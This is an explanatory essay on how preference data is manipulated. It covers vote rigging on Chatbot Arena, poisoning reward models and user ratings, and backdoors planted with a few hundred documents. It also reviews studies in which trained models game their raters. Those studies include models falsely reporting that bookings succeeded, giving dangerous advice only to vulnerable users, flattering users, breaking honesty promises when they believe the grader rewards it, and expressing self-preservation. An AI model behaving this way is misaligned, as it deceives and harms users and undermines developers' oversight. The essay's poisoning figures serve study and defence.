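Public leaderboards for AI models collect the same kind of comparison that trains a reward model. On Chatbot Arena, the best known of them, anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site fits the Bradley-Terry formula to the votes, scoring each model rather than each answer. A high rank brings publicity, customers and investment, so developers have a motive to cheat. The operator has published many past votes, so researchers can measure what cheating would achieve without interfering with the live site.

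### Why votes on other models matter

The fitted scores s satisfy one equation for each model i:

Σ n(i, j) × logistic(s(i) − s(j)) = wins(i)

The sum runs over every other model j, and n(i, j) is the number of votes between i and j. The scores must predict as many wins for each model as it actually got. If every pair of models has the same number of votes, a model with more wins gets a higher score.

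Ranking by total wins amounts to the Borda count, an election rule in which voters rank all the candidates and each candidate gets a point for every rival ranked below it. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Leaderboard Hacking* that leaderboards inherit this rule's well-known weaknesses. Kiribati, a Pacific island state, uses the rule in some elections, and tactical voting and nominating extra candidates have both worked there.

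Suppose voters compare three models, A, B and C, and cast 100 votes on each pair. B beats A by 54 to 46, A beats C by 66 to 34, and B beats C by 60 to 40.

| | A's wins | B's wins | C's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest votes | 112 | 114 | 74 |
| Three votes for B over C switched to C | 112 | 111 | 77 |
| Honest votes, with an identical copy of C added | 178 | 174 | 124 |

B leads at first. If a forger switches three votes from B to C, A takes the lead, even though no vote about A has changed. Adding a copy of C also puts A in the lead, because A beats C more often than B does. In both cases, B still beats A in direct comparisons.

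On a real leaderboard, some pairs of models are compared far more often than others, and the formula then adjusts each model's score for the strength of its opponents. The scores still depend on one another, so a vote between any two models can change the score of a third.

### How far false votes can move a model

Fleisig and colleagues tried several kinds of manipulation on a public set of more than 100,000 Chatbot Arena votes covering 55 models. They added up to 10,000 votes, about a tenth of the total, or up to ten copies of a model.

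| Method | Largest rise in rank |
|---|---|
| Tactical votes, recalculating the ranking to choose each one | 20 places |
| Tactical votes by a simple rule: favour the target, or else the weaker model | 15 places |
| Copies of a model that the target beats unusually often | 15 places |
| Questions of a kind the target answers well | 15 places |
| Copies and well-chosen questions together | 45 places |

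These are the best results for any model, and most models moved much less. Adding copies usually raised a model one to seven places, and the combined method raised only nine models more than ten places. However, many models could rise two or three places with false votes making up less than 2% of the total.

Of these methods, asking only questions that the target model answers well is the hardest to call cheating, because the voter may honestly prefer its answer every time. One model rose from 33rd to 18th place when the researchers added comparisons in Hungarian. They got similar results when they sorted questions by whether they involved mathematics, creativity or specialist knowledge, so a site that checked only for unusual languages would miss much of this manipulation.

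The easiest models to move are those just below a cluster of others with slightly higher scores. Near-ties also make the top of a ranking fragile even when nobody cheats. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) shows that removing two votes (0.003% of the total) from a Chatbot Arena dataset changed which model came first. The top two models were versions of GPT-4, and in both removed votes the second-placed version had lost to a much weaker model.

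The site hides the models' names until after the vote, so a forger who wants to vote tactically must first work out which models wrote the answers. Hiding the names is weak protection. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) identified a target model more than 95% of the time from little more than the words it used, because a forger can choose questions that different models answer differently. A company promoting its own model could identify it even more easily by logging everything the model writes or adding a hidden watermark.

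Huang and colleagues then used about 1.7 million past votes to simulate a forger who votes only when the target model appears. Raising the fifth-placed model to fourth took 322 votes, and raising it to first took 3,127. The lowest-ranked model needed only 381 votes to climb four places, partly because it had fewer honest votes to outweigh. But the site chooses which models appear in each comparison, so the forger would have needed about 206,000 comparisons to cast those 3,127 votes.

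A forger can avoid most of this waiting by voting on every pair. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) simulated this on a similar set of 1.7 million votes. When the forger knew every model's identity, 20,000 false votes raised the target by about ten places on average, compared with four for a forger who acted only when the target appeared. The target rose five or six places even when it appeared in none of the forger's comparisons. A few hundred votes were enough to raise a model with close rivals by one place.

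### Making false votes more expensive

Huang and colleagues write the cost of an attack as

cost = D + ⌈N/m⌉ × a + N × v

where D is the cost of building a tool that recognises the target, N is the number of comparisons the forger requests, m is the number that the site allows per account, a is the price of an account and v is the cost of each comparison. The half-brackets mean rounding up. With no defences, one account is enough and comparisons are nearly free, so the total is about D, which the researchers put at $440.

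Limiting each account's use raises the second term. With a limit of 100 comparisons per account, moving from fifth to first would take 2,060 accounts, and requiring a phone number or social media login would make each one more expensive. The site could also raise the third term by ignoring repeated questions. The forger would then need a new question and a newly trained tool for each comparison, at about $2.20 each, or roughly $450,000 for 206,000 comparisons. This would not stop a company that had watermarked its own model, because it could recognise its model's answers to any question.

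Huang and colleagues worked with the site's developers, who already blocked bots and limited each user's activity. The developers were also adding logins and more tests for automated voting.

Recognising false votes by their pattern is harder. A statistical test can catch users whose preferences differ from everyone else's, but a forger can defeat it by voting in line with the public ranking whenever the target model is absent. Huang and colleagues suggest showing each user a slightly altered ranking, so that forgers who copy it can be detected. Larger alterations catch more forgers but make the published ranking less accurate for everyone else.

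Min and colleagues tested similar checks on their own attacks. Suspending users who cast the same vote many times in a row removed 80% of the gain from one crude strategy. A test for unusual voters worked well against one of their two best strategies until the forger made about a fifth of the votes look normal. Detection then fell to 20%, and the forger kept more than 85% of the gain. They also tried discarding any vote that contradicted a strong prediction from past results. Even with the strictest version, the target model still rose six or seven places. Such a filter would also discard honest votes that contradict the prediction, protecting the existing ranking even if it is wrong.

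Fleisig and colleagues suggest changing how the site counts votes. Nauru, another Pacific state, uses a version of the Borda count that gives a voter's first choice one point, the second choice half a point and the third a third of a point. Tactics that work in Kiribati appear far less effective there. The researchers adapted this to Bradley-Terry by giving more weight to wins by highly ranked models. At the best setting, the largest gain from adding copies fell from 15 places to eight, but the average model's best gain rose from 2.74 places to 2.81. A stronger version raised that average to 4.39. They tested this defence only against added copies.

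One proposed defense against attackers who choose their questions well is to group similar questions and give each group equal weight, so that a thousand comparisons in Hungarian would not count as a thousand separate pieces of evidence. The proposal describes this method mathematically but does not test it. The method resembles FRAUDAR's use of lower weights for heavily reviewed products, and someone would still have to decide how much each group should count.

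### Private tests and published scores

A developer can also raise a score without false votes by entering many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. Google tested ten in the same period, and academic laboratories tested none.

Part of the benefit is luck. Suppose a developer enters 27 identical copies of a model, and chance typically moves each score by 10 points. On average, the highest score will be about 20 points too high. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law. On Chatbot Arena's scale, a 20-point lead means winning only about 53% of comparisons, but in a crowded ranking it can move a model up several places.

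Singh and colleagues tried a small version of this on the live site. They entered two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

The operator, Arena, replied that the uncertainty ranges for the identical copies overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer who is allowed to publish the higher score still benefits from noise. Arena's stronger point is that the effect of luck shrinks as the chosen model collects new votes. If the 20-point excess came from 2,000 votes, 2,000 new votes would cut it to about 10 points, and 18,000 would cut it to two. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It also noted that a simulation in the paper, which showed much larger gains, used an arbitrary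 figure for how much the versions differed.

The two sides also disagreed about fairness. Singh and colleagues said a few companies had the undisclosed privilege of testing models privately. Arena said it had published its policy in March 2024 and any developer could enter as many versions as its capacity allowed. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Arena said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since the start of 2025.

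The rest of the benefit comes from real differences between versions, so new votes do not remove it. Arena considers this useful because it helps developers find their best models. Singh and colleagues worry that developers find the version that best suits the site's voters, which may not be the best in general use. In their experiment, training on data from Chatbot Arena raised a model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a set of similar questions, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that this test was not evidence about human votes because an AI model had judged it.

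Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score and limit private testing, for example to three versions at a time. Arena instead promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. The new votes correct for lucky scores, but they don't stop developers from choosing a version to suit the voters.

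### From planted comparisons to ordinary users' ratings

A false vote on a leaderboard misleads people choosing a model, whereas false feedback in training data can change the model itself. In early experiments, the attacker had a good deal of control over that data.

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) added comparisons to two public datasets that developers use to train reward models, one of which consists of Reddit replies ranked by readers' votes. To get a model to mention a chosen company or group, such as Coca-Cola or refugees, favourably or unfavourably, the attacker wrote answers that did so. After they added 3,500 such comparisons to the Reddit data, or 1% of the total, the reward model preferred the planted answer to a good original one in 90% of cases, up from 65%. In the other dataset, the rate rose from 22% to 88% when just under 5% of the comparisons were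 planted.

Accuracy on ordinary comparisons stayed at about 72% in both cases, so a routine test of the reward model would not have revealed a problem. The researchers then trained language models to score well on these reward models. In most experiments, one round of this training at least doubled how often the model produced the wanted kind of answer. Using separate data for the reward model and the language model's first stage of training reduced the effect.

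*Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied an attacker who could reverse some of the choices people made between answers but could not add or rewrite answers. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter language model's safety training, reversing 0.3% of the choices succeeded almost every time. Other tasks often needed between 1% and 10%. Existing defences against false labels made almost no difference in the safety test. The researchers note that preferences have no correct answer to check against, so a reviewer can't tell a false choice from an unusual one. However, their attacker could see at least part of the dataset when picking which choices to reverse, which a user pressing thumbs-up can't do.

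In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker much closer to an ordinary user. This attacker can only write prompts and rate the answers. Because the model writes every answer, the attacker has to word a prompt so that the false answer sometimes appears, then approve it when it does. The MIT researchers simulated the resulting records for two open models with about 7 billion parameters each, and report their main results for one of them, Zephyr. They mixed 200 poisoned examples with 1,800 ordinary ones, so 10% of the examples were poisoned.

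They trained the model with KTO, a method that learns directly from thumbs up and thumbs down, without a separate reward model. For comparison, they also inserted false examples straight into the training data, as an attacker with privileged access could. The table shows the share of answers that matched what the attacker wanted.

| Attack | Choosing between two answers | Answering freely |
|---|---|---|
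| False claims, with privileged access | 97% | 93% |
| False claims about an invented animal, ordinary user | 51–65% | No effect |
| False financial news, ordinary user | 81% | No effect |
| Insecure computer code, ordinary user | 53% | 60% |

Before the attack, the model chose the false claim about the animal 5% of the time and the false financial news 34% of the time. Its score on a short test of general knowledge and reasoning went from 63.2% to 62.9% after the attack with privileged access and stayed near 60% after the ordinary user's attack.

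The difference between the two columns matters because people mostly ask chatbots open questions. When the model could answer freely, it reverted to its earlier answers, even after training on 5,000 examples of which 40% were poisoned. With 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, it gave the false answer 16% of the time. Insecure code was the exception. The researchers suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to teach it a new claim. The model can already write careless code, and a user might not notice it.

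The attack was also possible with DPO, which learns from pairs of answers, but it was much weaker than with KTO. The model trained with DPO chose the false claim about the animal only 11% of the time, compared with 51–65% under KTO, and gave it in 5% of open answers. Hillel and colleagues call the effects under the two methods comparable, which seems to understate the difference.

### Does honest feedback dilute false ratings?

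On a leaderboard, a few bad raters among millions of good ones generally have little effect, as many people assume. Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of false votes needed for a given rise grows in proportion to the total number of votes. They tested this only on datasets from a quarter to twice the size of the original. If it holds for larger ones, a rise that requires false votes equal to 2% of the total would take over 100,000 on Chatbot Arena's main leaderboard, which has more than 5 million votes.

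The number of false examples used to train a language model can matter more than their share of the data. Hillel and colleagues kept 100 poisoned examples of false financial news and increased the ordinary feedback to 10,000 examples. The model still chose the false news 73% of the time, though only about 1% of the data was poisoned.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found the same pattern on a much larger scale. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and planted backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. The largest model read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In every case, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model write gibberish after the trigger, and 100 were too few. For the largest model,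 those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

They also tested fine-tuning, a shorter stage of training that adapts an already trained model. For Llama-3.1-8B, increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned ones the attacker needed. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo gave similar results.

The difference probably arises because honest data dilutes false data only where the two disagree. A leaderboard has one score per model, so nearly every honest vote helps stabilize the ranking. A language model learns about many subjects, and an honest rating of a recipe does not correct a false claim about share prices. Hillel and colleagues explain their result in much the same way. In the backdoor experiments, ordinary text did not contain the trigger, so it could not teach the model to ignore the trigger.

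As a simplified example, suppose a system learns separately how much people approve of each kind of answer. One obscure kind has 20 honest ratings, all negative. A forger who adds 100 positive ratings raises its approval to 83%, no matter how many ratings other kinds of answer have. If the obscure kind had 10,000 honest negative ratings, the same forgery would raise its approval to only 1%. A real reward model does not keep the kinds of answer so separate.

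More users help against false ratings to the extent that some of them rate the answers under attack. Answers on popular subjects gain a good deal of protection this way, but answers about a small company's product or a rare medical condition may gain almost none. Search engines have a similar weakness with rare queries, where a few bought clicks can outnumber the real ones.

Adding clean data on the same subject can fail to protect a model against a backdoor. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that some poisoned examples had little or no effect alone but produced a backdoor once the researchers added clean examples of the same task, and the effect grew as they added more. Possibly, a model trained only on poisoned examples links the unusual behaviour to the whole task, and adding clean examples lets it learn that the behaviour occurs only with the trigger. Unrelated data weakened the effect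 but did not remove it.

The backdoor experiments did not use ratings, however. The attackers wrote the poisoned text themselves, which a chatbot user with a thumbs-up button can't do. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data gradually weakened one of their backdoors. They did not test whether any would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

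### What is known about deployed systems

None of these studies documents a real attack on the ratings of a deployed chatbot. Chatbot Arena's developers said in the paper by Huang and colleagues that they knew of no attempt to manipulate their leaderboard with false votes. This is mildly reassuring about leaderboards, since the operator can search its records for unusual voters. It is weaker evidence about chatbots, because a successful attack might change a model's answers on one narrow subject without changing its test scores.

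Hillel and colleagues tested the first step of their attack on a commercial model. GPT-5 gave the false answer in 43% of 150 attempts when asked in the right way, so a user could obtain the answer and approve it. The researchers could not test whether OpenAI would then train on those ratings or how it would filter them first. Commercial developers also combine users' ratings with paid raters' judgements and other rewards, as Meta did, and a small model trained on 2,000 examples is a poor guide to how much influence users' ratings keep in that mix.

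People who submit false ratings of a chatbot's answers would also have trouble telling whether the ratings had any effect. They would have to wait for the next version of the model, and even then they couldn't easily tell whether a change came from the false ratings or from something else the developer did. Someone rigging a leaderboard, by contrast, can watch the ranking and adjust, much as a spammer can check a page's place in the search results.

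The MIT attack depends on prompts that supply the false answer and ask the model to repeat it, so developers could ignore ratings of any answer whose main claim came from the user's prompt. This would also discard some honest feedback, for example from people who paste in a text and ask for a summary. It would not catch an attacker who waits for the model to make a useful mistake, such as writing insecure code unprompted, and then approves it.

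A developer could test its own model instead of relying on experiments with small ones. It could add a known number of false ratings to a copy of its feedback, run its usual filters and training, and then ask the resulting model open questions about the planted subject. Repeating this with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 false ratings, on both popular and obscure subjects, would show how many accounts an attacker would need.

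## When the trained model games its raters

Even if a developer removed every fake rating, the model could still behave badly, because people sometimes sincerely approve of flattery or of false statements they can't check.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. It began withdrawing the update four days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

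OpenAI trains its models with several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward, "which had been holding sycophancy in check."

A small change in weights can be enough to tip the balance. Suppose the main reward model gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while a model of users' ratings gives them 0.3 and 0.9. If the users' ratings count for 20% of the total, the frank answer wins by 0.70 to 0.66. At 30%, the flattering answer wins by 0.69 to 0.65. (These numbers are invented, and neither of OpenAI's accounts gives the real weights.)

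The update generally did well in OpenAI's standard tests. It also did well in an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave a small group of users the new version and compared their reactions with those of other users. But OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the product. A model trained to win thumbs-ups should do well on such a test whether or not its answers are good for people. None of the tests before release measured sycophancy.

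Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company released the update anyway because users had reacted well, and later called this the wrong decision. By Sunday, April 27, it could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The episode shows that a sycophantic model can pass a developer's usual tests, but it doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs ratings. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI suspected that several changes in the update had contributed, though each had looked beneficial by itself, and that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations had contributed in some cases. The company did not report retraining the model without the new reward to test its effect.

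OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to block a release over bad behaviour even if the A/B results were good. A few days earlier, in a shorter account called *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give far more weight to long-term satisfaction. That extra weight should help with advice people come to regret, but not with flattery they never recognise.

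### Learning whom to manipulate

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested how far this kind of training can go in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already safety-trained, and had other language models play the users and rate its answers. They collected conversations and trained the model on the best- and worst-rated ones with KTO, the method the MIT researchers used for false thumbs-ups. They then repeated the process with the updated model.

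The simulated users asked for emotional support, bookings, advice on risky choices, or political opinions. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The user could not see when the booking system failed, and the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. It told one user that skipping a dose of medicine after an organ transplant probably wouldn't make much difference. It also encouraged a chef who had survived an overdose to take heroin before a critic's visit.

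At first, all the simulated users rewarded such behaviour. Later, only some of the users seeking emotional support were vulnerable, and the researchers gave the model notes about each user's character. Even when just 2% were vulnerable, the model learned to treat them differently. In one test, a man described shouting at his staff and his wife. When the notes called him independent, the model praised him for recognising the harm and offered to explore the causes. When they called him gullible, it told him that his staff and family were weak and that he should assert his dominance.

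Honest ratings from the other 98% of users do not prevent this, because a chatbot can give different answers to different people. It earns the most approval by behaving well with most users and badly with those who reward bad behavior.

The notes made vulnerable users fairly easy to recognise. In further tests, where half of the users were vulnerable, the model could also tell users apart by subtle differences in their first messages or by their replies to its first answer. It was slightly worse at this in some of these tests.

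As a safeguard, Williams and colleagues first mixed in examples from standard safety datasets, but this did little even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. They then had another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly best. In the emotional support conversations, the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline cases that the filter missed. In the booking conversations, the filter could stop the model from falsely claiming that a booking had succeeded, but the model instead learned to talk people out of booking. It told someone worried about subtitles at a film festival to try a shorter film first, without mentioning that the booking system had failed.

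Two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity often showed little change after the harmful training. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores did not change. Adding the safety data improved the scores without making the model much less harmful to the people it targeted. Random checks could also miss the problem, since someone who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing nothing wrong if the model misbehaves with only one user in 50.

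The experiment shows that a model can learn to find and exploit vulnerable users, but it doesn't measure how many real users are vulnerable. The researchers wrote the instructions that made the simulated users reward bad advice, and they set the share of these users at 2%. Paid raters should be harder to target individually, because a model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer.

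### What the rater can check

Williams and colleagues cited an experiment by Wen and colleagues as evidence from real people. In that experiment, training on human preferences made a model better at convincing people that its answers were right, without making the answers more accurate. One task was to answer questions about a long story.

In 2025 researchers, including one who had helped lead the simulated-user study, checked the code for this experiment and found that the model was given only the beginning of each story. In about 88% of the training examples, that was not enough to work out the answer. The reward model was given none of the story, so it could not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, and training could do little except make the arguments more persuasive.

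The critics repeated one version of the experiment with a newer language model and different prompts, and let both models read the whole story. Accuracy rose above 70%, and they saw no sign of reward hacking. But they did not repeat the study with human judges, and they also saw no reward hacking when they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model and prompts. Their result therefore does not show that the shortened stories alone caused the original finding.

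Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the reward model's information on purpose, because real raters often have no time to read a long document. This reasonably describes some rating work, but the limit makes the experiment weak evidence that models learn to mislead raters who have the information they need. Ordinary chatbot users often don't have it. Someone who asks about an unfamiliar illness may have no way to check the answer, and the simulated customers could not see that their bookings had failed.

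### Fifteen versions of a chat model at Meta

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) is an unusually detailed account of how Meta trained a model on both paid raters' judgements and users' behaviour. The model plays characters created by users of Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The first seven of its 15 versions preceded the public launch in July 2024, and Meta released the other eight by April 2025.

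The goal was engagement, which Meta measured in two ways. Breadth is the share of measurement periods in which the average user was active. Depth is

total activity / number of users with any activity

which can rise simply because light users leave. If three people have activity levels of 10, 10 and 1, depth is 7. If the third person quits, it rises to 10, although breadth falls. Each measure is therefore hard to interpret without the other.

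For each version, trained annotators judged which of two replies was more engaging, and Meta trained Bradley-Terry reward models on their choices. Other models predicted whether users would, for example, continue the conversation within ten minutes or press thumbs-up. The annotators' preferences remained the main reward. Meta could control the quality of the annotators' work, but the data on user behaviour stayed noisy even after extensive filtering.

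Meta then tested each new version on users for seven days. Seven of the eight public releases increased engagement, raising breadth by up to 8.8% and depth by up to 19.4%. Version 12 left breadth almost unchanged (+0.05%) and reduced depth by 2.9%.

A reward model trained on conversations with real users had scored Version 12's replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50–65% for successful releases. A second reward model, trained on conversations from internal testing, did so only 43.7% of the time. Emoji use had also jumped. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed Version 12 toward replies that the first reward model could not score reliably.

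After this, the team treated a large gap between the two reward models as a warning. It also kept win rates below 65%, with 60% as the ideal. This is a sensible precaution, since a very high score may mean the policy has found a weakness in the reward model. But the 65% limit is based on one failure among eight releases, and other products may need a different limit.

Reward models also went out of date quickly. One trained on data up to November 2024 predicted 62% of the annotators' choices in the next batch of existing conversations and 55% in live ones, the latter only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. After Meta trained a new model on data that included this batch, the figures rose to 74% and 67%.

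Nie and colleagues judged models of user behaviour unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning because they had found four biases that a policy could exploit.

| What users did | What a reward model could learn |
|---|---|
| Gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question, but gave one to the final answer | To favour long answers over useful questions |
| Pressed thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery and goodbyes are common | To favour flattery |
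| Gave very different proportions of positive and negative reactions in different uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation | To recognise the kind of conversation instead of judging the reply |
| Reacted partly to what had happened earlier in the conversation | To score the user's earlier mood instead of the latest reply |

ImplicitRM is meant to remove the bias that comes from differences in how often people react, but estimating those rates would not fix the other problems. For example, a user may press thumbs-up because the whole conversation was useful, while the training data records it as approval of a cheerful goodbye.

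Meta still used its predictions of thumbs-ups and continued conversations, but in a more limited way. It generated several replies to the same message, used the predictions to help rank them, and trained the next version to imitate the best. This gives the model less opportunity to exploit errors in the predictions than reinforcement learning does, because the new version copies replies that existing models have written.

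Correcting the reward model did not always solve the problem. In one experiment, Meta removed all emojis from the replies before the reward model scored them, but the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Nie and colleagues attribute this to the policy copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation, and they now clean those messages as well.

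The increases in engagement show that the method met Meta's goal, but they don't show that users were better off. People may return to a chatbot because they enjoy it, because it flatters them, or because they find it hard to stop. Meta screened for safety and tracked problems such as refusals of harmless requests, but the report does not list sycophancy among its main measures of reply quality. If version 12 had increased engagement through flattery, the A/B test would have counted it as a success.

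### How far to push a reward model

Version 12's high score and poor results fit a pattern that OpenAI researchers had measured in 2022. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used a large reward model, called the gold model, in place of human raters. The researchers trained smaller reward models on the gold model's comparisons of pairs of answers. They then optimised answers for the smaller models and scored those answers with the gold model.

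They measured the amount of optimisation by how far the new policy had moved from the original one. This distance, called the KL divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)), the term in the penalty that OpenAI used for InstructGPT. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, then for a policy that writes n answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, the improvement according to the gold model was about

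R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

Here α sets how quickly answers improve at first, and β sets how quickly the reward model's mistakes cancel that improvement. The improvement peaks at d = α/(2β). With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is 1.25 at d = 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. At d = 4, the improvement has fallen to 0.8, although the smaller model's scores are still rising. Reinforcement learning gave a similar rise and fall, with log d replacing the d inside the brackets.

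Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the damage. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early and did not give better answers at any given distance from the starting model, though the researchers warned that this might depend on their settings.

Ordinary random errors could not explain the fall, because they would make high scores overstate the quality of the chosen answers without making those answers worse. The researchers mainly blamed the extremal form of Goodhart's law. For instance, a reward model may learn from ordinary examples that longer answers are better, and then favour absurdly long ones.

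Companies that collect users' ratings have far more data than the researchers used, but more data brings quickly diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proved that in a simplified model, with M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average improvement cannot exceed

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the spread in the quality of answers and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The limit from K comes from how far the policy may move. For the limit from M, note that M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The comparisons say nothing about any other answer, so a policy can do no better than to choose the best of these. In a large random sample, the best answer exceeds the average by an amount that grows only with the square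 root of the logarithm of the sample's size.

If the improvement is proportional to √log M, then doubling the improvement that 1,000 comparisons can achieve takes a trillion comparisons. The formula also implies that a developer should let K grow roughly with log M, so ten times as much feedback justifies moving the policy only slightly further from its starting point.

Aouad and colleagues checked this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, smaller reward models and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. A curve based on √log M explained 95–99% of the variation in the best improvement, but one based on log M did almost as well, and slightly better in two of the tests with noisy choices. The evidence is therefore stronger for diminishing returns than for the exact formula.

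In both studies, the gold model's scores were correct by definition. Real raters can be wrong about what is good for them, and the 2022 paper named this as a source of overoptimisation that it did not measure. Version 12 seems to have failed because a reward model wrongly predicted what users would find engaging, an error that newer data can correct. In the GPT-4o A/B test, however, users did seem to like the new version. If people rate flattery highly, collecting more of their ratings will only make the reward model better at predicting those high ratings.

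### Answers that spoil their own ratings

The policy being trained often writes the answers that people compare, so its habits affect what the reward model can learn. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, studied what happens when an unwanted habit appears mainly in a model's better answers. A rater chooses an answer because it is more helpful, but the record shows only the choice, so the reward model may learn to favour the habit as well. This can happen without feedback poisoning and without the policy knowing it is being trained.

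The researchers created the problem deliberately by training a 7-billion-parameter model to write either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor one that did not whenever a prompt contained "can you". GPT-4.1 ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. In 41% of the resulting pairs, only the preferred answer mentioned AI, while in 0.12% only the rejected one did. Human raters produced a similar imbalance, at 36% and 1.3%.

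Given two similar answers, GPT-4.1 ranked the one without the word "AI" higher 79% of the time. But a reward model trained on its rankings gave the higher score to the answer with "AI" in 77% of similar pairs. The researchers then trained the policy, and the share of its answers that mentioned AI rose from 19% to 100%. Just choosing the highest-scoring of 16 answers raised the share from 20% to 60%.

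Nine other habits became more common when the researchers selected high-scoring answers, including promoting Coca-Cola, making sexist claims and expressing a wish for self-preservation. Switching to an outside reward model that did not favour the word "AI" did not prevent the effect, because that model still picked the better answers and those contained the word. The effect disappeared only when answers with and without the habit were about equally good. Even a slight difference in quality raised the rate from 11% to 33%.

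Several existing remedies reduced the habit but also lost much of the improvement in quality. Two reward models designed to resist such errors limited the habit to 59% and 67% of answers. The policies trained with them beat the original model in 64% and 70% of comparisons, whereas a policy that had fully adopted the habit won more than 90%. Collecting new comparisons from each updated policy eventually slowed the spread of the habit, but it also slowed the improvement in quality.

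A developer who suspects a habit could rewrite good answers without it and add pairs that differ only in that habit to the training data. This follows from the finding about equally good answers, but Hahm and colleagues did not test it. It also would not help with a habit that nobody has noticed, and their method for detecting the problem had a false positive rate of 56%.

No one knows how often ordinary training produces such a strong link between quality and an unwanted habit. Training on the biased comparisons had a smaller effect on models without the link. One model's use of "AI" rose from 10% to 21% of answers, and another's rose from 11% to 15%.

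### Models that side with the grader

A policy can exploit a reward model without any internal representation of it. Some newer models, however, reason explicitly about the grader, meaning whatever scores their work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defines reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

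This is hard to observe, because a model that follows its developer's intentions and one that follows the grader behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developer intends. The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run meant to improve its abilities, with no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents implying that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and another copy on documents implying the reverse. They used training instead of putting these claims in the prompt because a model may recognise such a prompt as a test.

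They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the later version depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions also tended to side more with the grader over users or developers on trivial matters of style, such as which quotation marks to use, though the strength of this trend varied. Results changed little between versions when the documents described a conflict that did not involve the grader, so the later versions had not just become easier to influence with invented documents.

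A similar difference appeared in another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, after training that taught it to cheat on tests. On average, beliefs about the grader shifted the original model's behaviour by 33 percentage points and the cheating model's by 86.

This experiment comes closer to the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, which the 2022 study of overoptimisation left out because its models were too weak. However, the versions of o3 were unfinished, and safety training might have changed the results. The documents also described an automated grader of tasks, not a reward model built from users' ratings, so the experiment does not show that training on thumbs-ups would have the same effect.

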